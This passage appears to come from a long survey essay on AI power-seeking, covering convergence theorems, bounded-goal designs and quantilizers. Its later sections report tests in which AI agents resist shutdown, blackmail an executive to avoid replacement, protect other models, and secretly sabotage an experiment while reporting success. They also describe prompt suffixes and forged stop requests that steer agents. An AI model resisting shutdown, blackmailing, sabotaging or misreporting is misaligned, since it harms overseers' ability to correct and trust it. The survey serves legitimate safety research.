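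The best reply to Thorstad is that anyone who applies the theorems must justify how they describe the states. Two states should count as separate only if they lead to different futures or if some goal the agent might have rewards them differently. This is hard to judge when the agent could have any goal. A goal-conditioned agent comes with a list of the goals it accepts, so we can merge two states whenever every goal on the list gives them the same reward and taking the same action in either one leads to states we have also merged with each other.

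If no accepted goal refers to anything in Dreamland, all of Dreamland becomes a single state that no goal rewards. An agent whose goal is outcome 57 has no reason to go there, so teaching it about Dreamland wouldn't make it any safer. The state description also omits spoons, unless achieving some goal requires them.

Merging also reduces the number of ways to stay on. Pac-Man has thousands of cycles available while he is alive, but most of them matter little if the only accepted goals are eating the cherry and eating the apple. The argument for avoiding shutdown then depends on how many distinct goals require survival, here two, rather than on how many screens are possible.

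A developer could still bring Dreamland back by adding thousands of goals that each specify one of its states. Most of the goals the network accepts as input really would lead there then. If nobody used those goals, weighting each goal by how often it is requested would give them no weight.

### A theorem about resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. Their universe consists of several regions. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region and divides its resources among them. Some actions need resources, some use them up, and some produce more. A resource can be energy or matter, but it can also be a technology. The model makes three main assumptions:

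- Regions affect one another only through the agent's shared pool of resources.
- The agent's utility is a sum of separate utilities for the regions, and only the final state counts.
- The agent finds the best possible strategy.

The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility doesn't depend on what happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that produces new resources and preserves whatever it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. Strictly, their definition excludes this example, because it requires every step to preserve resources and the panels take time to return that energy.

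Their Theorem 2 concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get elsewhere without resources from this region. Suppose that a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than $u$, and would use only resources that the plan leaves free. Then every optimal strategy includes at least one resource-producing action in the region. Any strategy without such an action gets at most $u$ elsewhere, and the region contributes the same utility either way, so the plan with the cheap lunch is better.

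Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ by $\Delta u$ in the agent's utility, the plan has to be worth more than $u+\Delta u$ for the theorem to apply. Suppose the agent can get 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If $\Delta u$ is 3, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. If $\Delta u$ is 5, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent might leave the region alone.

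Each theorem applies to any single goal that meets its conditions and doesn't count goals, so we can check a goal-conditioned agent one input at a time. The environment has to offer resources that the agent can get easily, and the agent has to achieve the goal better with them than without them. The 2021 conjecture doesn't include the second condition. In the example with 100 outcomes, that condition holds for 90 goals by assumption, but for a real agent someone would have to find out whether it holds.

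The requirement that gathering resources barely interfere with the agent's goal is stronger than it looks. Only the final state counts in this model, so delay doesn't matter, and the agent can act in every region at once, whereas a delivery robot can be in only one place at a time. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources it didn't need would only delay the milk.

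The theorems also guarantee only one resource-producing action, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. They support the larger claim with an example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of $m$ bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

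If one region has a weight of zero and the others together contain at least $m$ zeros, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If the region's weight is positive, the agent still burns its bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this region to the part of the universe where people live. But the agent consumes nearly everything because each additional 1 always raises its utility. An agent with a modest goal that needs three units of energy would have no reason to burn a fourth bit.

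Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a result of this kind is about how an agent trades one value against another, and adds little to familiar discussions of such trade-offs. In the numerical example, the outcome depends on whether $\Delta u$ is 3 or 5. Thorstad also objects that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. The designers of a goal-conditioned agent largely determine $\Delta u$ when they decide what a goal can describe. If the reward depends only on where a box ends up, $\Delta u$ is zero for everything else in the room.

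### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney uses a more general model, without regions or step-by-step rewards. From any point in a decision tree, an agent can choose among several lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. It has more power if it has a wider range to choose from. Tarsney asks what an agent with a random utility function would choose, and unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

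He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose that position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. The result depends on what "a wider range" means:

| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
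|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other position, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery in the other position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each in every direction | Strict |

Survival usually gives at least strict convergence. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney supposes that it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Money or computing power would give absolute convergence if it helped with every possible end, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. If an agent can already shut itself down with certainty, no resource can improve its chance of achieving that goal, so absolute convergence fails for that agent.

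Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

An agent that is happy with anything except one disastrous outcome prefers to rule that outcome out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers to make that outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of utility function is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of the agent's goals.

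The format of a goal-conditioned agent's goals can determine what counts as power for it. The position with the boost is better for all ten goals if every input has the form "reach this outcome", and the position with the veto is better for all ten if every input has the form "avoid this outcome". An engineer who wants to know what counts as power for an agent should therefore start by checking which kinds of goal it accepts.

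### Power over people

Under all of these definitions, an agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all want the same toppings but would go along with any member's suggestion, so each member has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

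Turner and colleagues cite earlier work on a game between an agent and a human, in which the agent behaved adversarially when it minimised the human's empowerment. Other studies found that maximising human empowerment made agents helpful. This shows that a person's loss of options can be harmful. But the agents were optimising empowerment directly, so we can't tell from this whether an agent with some other goal would reduce people's options as a side effect.

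Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent with no preferences about people would trade with them only while it gained more from trade than from force. They also argue that the agent would not leave Earth alone just because space has more energy. Each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and an agent that can act everywhere at once would collect that energy too, unless doing so used more resources than it gained. The argument is sound within the model, but it is weaker for an agent that has to choose where to spend its time, or that people can effectively oppose.

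Gallow doubts that random desires would favour eliminating humanity. A plan to do so could leave a lot to chance because it depends on how people respond. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions. These points are reasons for uncertainty, but they don't show that the agent would be harmless.

The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney shows that most agents that maximise expected utility would pursue such a chance, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal, and a failed attempt to gain such power would reduce that to zero. The attempt is worthwhile if it is more than about 60% likely to succeed. If the agent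 starts with a 95% chance, the threshold rises to about 95%. In a world with many capable rivals, few agents would get such an opportunity, and Tarsney thinks that convergence would then be of relatively little use for predicting what they would do.

To predict that a goal-conditioned agent will seek power over people, we would need to know that some of its goals require something that people control or could prevent. We would also need to know that the agent can overpower or deceive them, that doing so is easier than asking or trading, and that neither its goal nor its training gives it a strong enough reason not to. A delivery robot may often find a person blocking a doorway, but the easiest way through is usually to ask them to move.

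## Goals that are bounded or easy to satisfy

An agent has little reason to gather resources if it can already do its task well. A delivery robot with a charged battery and a clear corridor doesn't need a second battery. Designers can try to create this situation on purpose by giving the agent a modest goal, and there are at least five ways to do so:

| Kind of limit | Example | Do extra resources still raise the score? |
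|---|---|---|
| Bounded value | One delivery earns 1 point, and nothing earns more | Yes, if they make success more likely |
| Threshold | Any plan with a 90% chance of success is good enough | Only if the agent would otherwise miss the threshold |
| Short horizon or heavy discounting | A late delivery earns less | Only if they pay off quickly |
| Episode that ends at success | The run stops when the parcel arrives | Before success yes, afterwards no |
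| Penalty on side effects | The robot loses points for borrowing equipment | Only if they gain more than the penalty takes away |

### From 95% to 99%

Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel directly, with a 0.95 chance of success. It can also spend ten extra steps gathering resources first, such as a spare battery and a pass key, which raises the chance to 0.99. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the direct plan takes $k$ steps, its expected return is $0.95\gamma^k$, and gathering first returns $0.99\gamma^{k+10}$. A robot that maximises its return therefore gathers only if

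$$\gamma^{10}>\frac{0.95}{0.99},\quad\text{or}\quad \gamma>0.9959 \text{ approximately.}$$

The length of the delivery doesn't affect which plan is better, because the delivery discounts both by the same factor, $\gamma^k$. Without that factor, the direct plan is worth 0.95, while gathering is worth 0.895 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.980 at $\gamma=0.999$.

A discount factor that keeps a slow robot on the direct route may stop working if the robot gets faster or its users give it a harder task. If the robot learned to gather the same resources in four steps, gathering would be worth 0.951 at $\gamma=0.99$, just enough to make it the better plan. If the task were harder and the direct plan had only an even chance of success, the ten-step detour would be worthwhile for any $\gamma$ above about 0.934.

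A deadline is stricter, because a robot with fewer than $k+10$ steps can't finish the longer plan. A penalty for gathering resources prevents it only if the penalty is larger than the benefit. Without discounting, gathering raises the expected score by 0.04, so any larger penalty prevents it, but the same penalty might be far too small for a task that the robot can hardly do without extra resources. Resources can also help an agent avoid penalties. If the robot loses points for scratching doors, it has a new reason to acquire padding.

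### Paying for certainty

Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It has no use for another paperclip after that, but a sensible agent is never completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it could keep building cameras and computers to check. Each check makes success slightly more probable, and the goal includes no penalty for checking. Limiting the value of success therefore doesn't limit how much effort the agent spends on it.

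The argument depends on checking carrying no penalty. Once the AI is 99.9999% sure, further checks can add at most a millionth of the value of success, so even a very small penalty would outweigh the benefit. Discounting penalizes checking only when checking delays the reward. If the AI has already made the paperclips and checks them afterwards, the checks delay nothing, so the designer needs an explicit penalty for using resources or a rule that ends the episode.

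A milder version of bounded value makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Forethought, a research organisation, notes in a reply on its newsletter that its proposal for risk-averse AIs works this way and is compatible with maximising expected utility. Such an agent would turn down many gambles on enormous gains, possibly including a risky attempt to take power. But it could also have more reason than other agents to build up reserves, just as people who dislike risk buy insurance.

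### When many plans are good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. The robot can accept either plan if the threshold is 0.90, but at 0.97 it must gather, because the direct plan's expected score is too low.

A low threshold removes the need for resources, but the robot still has to choose among the acceptable plans. Turner and Tadepalli consider a satisficer that picks one of them uniformly at random. Suppose the robot has one direct plan and nine plans that gather resources first, and all ten meet the threshold of 0.90. The robot then gathers resources 90% of the time, even though it doesn't need them, whereas a maximiser with $\gamma=0.99$ would never gather them.

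A satisficing Pac-Man shows the same tendency in Turner and Tadepalli's example. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death and the two fruits in six ways, and he accepts any outcome that meets a threshold of 3. He always survives in the two arrangements where death has utility 0. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so he has an even chance of surviving. On average, he survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser does.

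The result relies on the satisficer choosing at random among complete plans. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A robot that took random actions would rarely complete ten steps of gathering. A satisficer that checked its plans from shortest to longest and took the first acceptable one would always choose the direct plan. Their theorem about choices that depend only on expected utility doesn't cover this rule, because the rule also depends on plan length. In this example the satisficer avoids gathering because of its tie-breaking rule, since the threshold allows the direct plan but doesn't require it.

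An older objection to satisficers is that they might build a maximiser, since doing so can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) raises this objection while summarising Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, which are meant to avoid the problem.

### Quantilizers and human behaviour

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to $D$. With $q=1$, it imitates people. As $q$ approaches 0, it picks the best action that a person might take.

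Turner and Tadepalli's result about quantilizers assumes that $D$ is uniform. If the robot's ten plans are equally likely and it doesn't discount, the nine gathering plans rank highest, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ always gathers. If $D$ instead comes from people, who take the direct plan 98% of the time and gather 2% of the time, the top 10% consists of the 2% that is gathering and 8% that is direct plans, so the quantilizer gathers 20% of the time.

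The proof breaks down for this second robot because swapping the utilities of two plans doesn't change how often people choose them. A different guarantee takes its place. For any action $a$,

$$P(a)\leq\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If people take an action once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes it at most 1% of the time. So if actions do some harm that the utility function leaves out, this quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of imitating people. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilizers are optimal among strategies with a guarantee of this kind. If seizing resources or building a maximiser is rare enough in $D$, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however high its utility.

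How well quantilization protects against power-seeking depends on the base distribution. People who want to keep a website online during a sale often rent servers, so a quantilizer with that goal would probably rent them too. For a very ambitious goal, the few people who succeed may all have gathered money and allies first, and their plans would then fill the top fraction. A goal-conditioned quantilizer therefore needs a base distribution for each goal, and the distributions for demanding goals may contain a lot of power-seeking.

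Acting one step at a time weakens the guarantee much further. If gathering requires ten particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with probability 0.1, the person completes the sequence once in ten billion attempts on average. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that chooses among whole plans completes it at most once in a billion attempts. But if it quantilizes each action separately and the gathering action always ranks highest, it can complete the sequence every time. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers. Most goal-conditioned policies choose their actions one at a time.

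Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization's guarantee is useful. It is the best available if the explicit score can overrate actions without limit but underrate them only by a fixed amount, as when the score doesn't measure the harm from seizing resources. If the score can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee.

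Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simple environments by ranking the demonstrations and imitating the top fraction $q$. In each environment, an agent trained to maximise the explicit score exploited a flaw in it. In a pinball game, the designer wanted normal play, but the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and kept scoring. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted in all three environments. They clearly beat plain imitation only with $q=0.01$ in a task where a simulated figure hops forward, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. None of the tasks offered an opportunity to seek power. Forethought still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

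### Aiming at a target level

A satisficer accepts any score at or above a threshold, including the maximum. SatisfIA, a research project involving Jobst Heitzig, instead studies agents that try to hit a target. In *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, the agent's goal is to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number, with no assumption that more is better.

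For example, a household robot buys apples in packs of three, and its target is 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. It can also take a bus that reaches the market in time with probability 2/3. If the bus is on time, the robot buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Both plans average 2.5 apples.

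An agent can meet its target on average and still be unsafe. The simplest way to meet the target is to maximise with some probability and minimise otherwise. An agent that used this method to restore the average global temperature might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities chosen to give the right average. The project's algorithm can instead choose intermediate actions, and it revises the target after each step based on what has happened. It provably achieves the target expected total if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct.

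If the delivery robot's target is instead a success rate of exactly 0.95, the direct plan achieves it, and gathering resources first would overshoot. But the robot could also hit the target by gathering resources and then deliberately failing to deliver about 4% of the time. The exact target removes the reward for gathering without ruling it out. If the robot chose at random among all the plans that hit the target, its choice would again depend only on expected utility, so the theorem of Turner and Tadepalli would also apply to it.

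The agent therefore needs another reason to prefer the direct plan. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once and discuss safety criteria for choosing among the actions that remain. One measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, which could come from observing people. Another, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the future would be if the agent tried to make it as unpredictable as possible:

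$$H(s)=\log\sum_a \exp H(s,a)$$

Here $H(s)$ is 0 in a terminal state, and $H(s,a)$ is the corresponding value after action $a$, including any randomness in the environment. If the environment is deterministic, $H(s)$ is the logarithm of the number of action sequences the agent can still take. A robot with eight possible sequences left has a disordering potential of about 2.1, compared with 0 for a robot that has permanently shut down.

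POWER is also low when few options remain, so an agent that prefers a low disordering potential has a reason to give up options that its task doesn't need. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria outright, since that would be another form of extreme optimisation. They suggest choosing actions at random, with the criteria used to make safer actions more likely. They don't test whether this prevents power-seeking, and their guarantees hold only in a known, finite environment in which no state can recur.

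It is also unclear how to get these guarantees from a trained network. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* assumes that programmers must write the core decision algorithm by hand, which excludes using a single large network as the policy. The closest existing design it identifies is the Decision Transformer, a network that takes a desired return as input and outputs actions meant to achieve it. This makes it a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a number. An operator can request a moderate return, but whether the network achieves it without gathering unnecessary resources depends on the training data.

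### Reaching a goal and staying there

When designers of goal-conditioned agents choose a scoring rule, they often also decide whether the goal is bounded. "Be in the lab" can mean that the episode ends when the robot arrives, or that the robot earns a point for every step it spends there. The agents in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* needed more stable bodies for the second kind of goal. The choice of scoring rule can also change whether an agent gathers resources.

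Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, and the robot again has a 0.95 chance of reaching its goal directly and a 0.99 chance after ten steps of gathering. If the episode ends on arrival, the direct plan wins by 0.95 to 0.895. Now let the robot earn 1 point per step for as long as it stays, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 at each step that it breaks down permanently. The extra resources reduce this to 1 in 10,000. Measured from the time the direct plan would arrive, the expected returns are

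$$\frac{0.95}{1-0.99\times0.999}\approx86.4\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.99\times0.99^{10}}{1-0.99\times0.9999}\approx88.7.$$

The robot now gathers first, even though the discount factor and destination are the same. A designer who needs some stability could require the robot to stay for 20 steps and then end the episode. In this example, the direct plan would again score higher, at about 0.93 to 0.89.

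The common scoring rule that subtracts 1 point per step until success also needs care, because a long time limit can encourage resource-seeking even though the robot has nothing to gain after it succeeds. Suppose there is no discounting, the episode ends at success, and a failed attempt keeps losing points until a time limit of $T$ steps. The direct plan then loses $0.95k+0.05T$ points on average, and gathering first loses $0.99(k+10)+0.01T$. Gathering first loses fewer points if $T$ exceeds $k+247.5$.

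Under this rule, the robot's behavior also depends on how the designer scores a shutdown. If shutting down ends the episode and stops the penalties, the robot does best by switching itself off immediately. Penalizing it for the remaining steps solves that problem but gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it arrives.

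## Language-model agents that follow instructions

The designers of a delivery robot write its scoring rule, so they can calculate how a late parcel or a borrowed battery affects the score. A language model has no such rule for the instruction "get this report out by five", so people have to test whether it will disable an off switch to meet the deadline.

### Fitting the theorem to a prompt

For such an agent, the goal input $g$ is text that combines the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, with the user's request. The outcomes are whatever the agent does with its tools. Let $A$ contain the runs in which the agent leaves a shutdown script alone, and $B$ the runs in which it disables the script. To apply the counting theorem, we would need permuted variants of every instruction that favours $A$.

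The first difficulty in applying the theorems to instruction-following agents is that they require permuting goals. A robot arm's targets are all positions on one table, so any target can replace another. "Fix this bug" and "book a flight" don't share a set of outcomes, and replacing one with the other usually means changing the files and tools as well. A tester could write twenty tasks for a single workspace and count over those, but the result would describe only the tasks the tester chose.

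Instructions also have unstated limits. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space doesn't want it to delete the family photographs. Two prompts can name the same task but allow different means, as when one of them adds "do whatever it takes".

The biggest mismatch between the theorems and these agents is that much of a model's training still applies when the task changes. Suppose the earlier agent, with 100 outcomes of which 90 need an extra resource, scores each plan by its chance of completing the task, minus a fixed penalty $c$ if the plan breaks a rule. Suppose also that it can get the resource only by breaking a rule, which raises its chance of success from 0 to 0.9. With $c=0.5$, it breaks the rule for all 90 goals, and with $c=1$ it does so for none. The original proof swaps which outcome counts as success, but the swaps don't change which plans are penalized, so with $c=1$ they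 no longer change whether the agent breaks the rule.

Trained refusals are more complicated than a single number, but they have a similar effect. An experiment therefore bears on retargetability if it changes the task, or whether power helps with the task, while keeping the rules the same. If it changes only what the prompt permits, it measures how well the model follows instructions about which methods it may use.

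### What models write about power

InstrumentalEval, which He, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a set of 76 written tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, the model manages a small team and, after a member falls ill, has to report to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. The model only writes an answer, and a second model judges whether it shows the behaviour in question. Some prompts are leading, such as one about a climate conference that invites the model to describe steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

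*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) ran these tasks on 16 checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones. The last training stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% interval | Agreement between two judges |
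|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, and the two judges disagreed most at step 200. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between supervised tuning and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

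Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks maths answers gives a model little reason to seek resources or deceive anyone, but they allow that the final model may simply be less likely to express such reasoning. They kept the tasks fixed and changed the network, so the results describe the effect of training rather than retargeting. Turner and Tadepalli predicted that more capable training would produce more power-seeking, and these figures don't support that prediction. They are also a weak test of it, because a model gains nothing by writing about an escape plan.

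The designers chose each task, with its own scenario and temptation, to bring out a particular behaviour, so the final model's 9 tasks out of 76 also don't measure the share of goals that favour power.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the same tasks but changed the prompt. One suffix told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other demanded transparency and forbade deception, shutdown resistance and self-replication, among other things. Six versions of the open model Qwen3 gave these rates of instrumental answers:

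| Qwen3 model | Encouraging suffix | Forbidding suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Both suffixes nearly tell the model which answer to give, and the Base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, respond to them least. Hoscilowicz reports no run without a suffix, so we can't tell whether the encouraging suffix raised the rate more than the forbidding one lowered it. Refusals account for part of the difference. The 30B Instruct model refused 19.7% of tasks under the forbidding suffix and 12.7% under the encouraging one.

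The experiment shows that a sentence about means can outweigh everything else in these prompts. This helps an operator who wants restraint, and, as Hoscilowicz points out, it equally helps an attacker, especially with an open model. But the task stayed the same under both suffixes, so the large gaps don't show that changing the task would make these models seek power.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

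*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the best-known shutdown test, in which Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem, and partway through they learned that running it again would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

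An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that shutdown mattered even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad finds the initial result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He objects that nothing harmful was at stake, that this is a single study of a single task, that the persistent resistance came largely from one model, and that better instructions remove the behaviour.

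In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the company's interpretability team recreated a shutdown test and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the call that would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, 84% with an advance warning to comply, and 100% with a message that said shutdown took priority over the maths task. It still complied every time when the team told it that a newer model would replace it. In many of the runs where it didn't comply, the model considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

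In a variant much more relevant to retargeting, the team restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown message after the model had submitted its answers. Staying on no longer helped with the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. An agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before, though Google DeepMind acknowledges that a mild preference for survival could have gone unnoticed.

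One commenter on the post distinguishes "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would stop the current task, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself that comes from training. Another replies that the narrow kind is already worrying because the same reasoning applies to so many tasks. The counting theorem concerns the narrow kind, since it counts the goals under which an agent avoids shutdown, and none of those goals has to include a desire to survive. However, the maths test provides only one goal to count.

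*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how models responded to a stop request inserted at a randomly chosen point in a recording of an agent at work. The six requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning about an emergency elsewhere, and the model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The study ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six requests and ten positions.

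| Source of the tasks | Non-compliance, all models | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| SWE-chat (sessions with real developers) | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

Stop requests usually arrived before the task was finished. An agent that cared only about its task would have refused most of them, so something else, probably the request itself, determined nearly all of these responses. Telling an agent to stop is like giving a goal-conditioned agent the goal of shutting down, and an agent that follows its latest instruction will pass. The test doesn't show what the same agent would do if a technician went to unplug it without telling it to stop. Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent could score perfectly while manipulating people so that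 they never ask it to stop.

Some of the refusals look task-driven. A separate model sorted the stated reasons, and "the task comes first" accounted for 12% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. Moonshot's Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but still postponed stopping, because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. But on Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious.

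Agents were more likely to disobey a stop request when they could not verify who sent it. In runs without the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In another test, the agents read files that contained forged stop requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. A model that rarely resists stop requests may therefore be obeying them regardless of who sent them.

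### Blackmail and sabotage

Anthropic's agentic-misalignment test (Lynch et al., 2025) puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email. The model reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Many leading models of the time threatened to reveal the affair, some in more than 80% of runs.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a follow-up with smaller models, switches parts of the story on and off. In the full version, the model has a goal of serving American interests, the company has turned to a global strategy, and replacement is imminent. Each figure comes from 100 runs:

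| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat of replacement | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This pattern is roughly what instrumental reasoning would produce. Replacement matters to an agent with a goal if its successor won't pursue that goal, and a conflict with the company isn't urgent if the agent isn't about to be replaced. The threat of replacement alone almost never led to blackmail, which counts against a general survival drive in these three models. However, the two pressures together also make a more dramatic story, so a model that was continuing the story could show the same pattern.

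The follow-up also found that three prompt lines declaring all strategies acceptable raised the blackmail rate from 18% to 68% for Ministral and from 28% to 61% for Gemma, while a safety instruction cut it to 8% and 15%, respectively. The goal and the threat were the same in all these runs, so these larger differences, like the effect of the suffixes on InstrumentalEval, show that the models are susceptible to prompts.

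Testers can use Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public version of the test, to run the same scenario with an explicit goal, a latent goal, an ambiguous goal, no goal, or swapped goals. Swapping goals, unlike removing one, is the closest these tests come to one of the theorem's permutations, though a single swap wouldn't establish a tendency across many goals.

Anthropic explains its own model's behaviour differently. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, the scenario may have led the model to repeat a pattern from that text, much as a robot that sees a familiar table repeats the task it learned there. The smaller models' results when only the threat was present don't fit a simple version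 of this explanation, but those weren't Anthropic's models.

Other dispositions may have even less to do with the assigned task. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other models. The researchers suggest that this behavior comes from a general aversion to harming other agents, or from patterns learned from human data. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help an agent with its own task, so counting assigned goals wouldn't predict it.

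*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer scenarios and separates two kinds of failure. In harmful compliance, the model does something harmful that the user wants. For example, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional founder mislead investors and deleted a record of a $35,000 payment to him. In agentic misalignment, the model acts against its instructions for reasons of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to run an experiment that would remove certain internal representations from a model. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly altered or sabotaged the work, in one case by replacing the approved data with zeros and reporting success. It intervened openly in another 8. The other models tested also intervened, but they almost always told the team.

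Harmful compliance results from what operators ask for, whereas the sabotage results from dispositions that persist when a model is given an instruction. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored them to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank models or predict behaviour in ordinary use. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also raised the possibility that the situation was a test.

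### When the shortcut stops being useful

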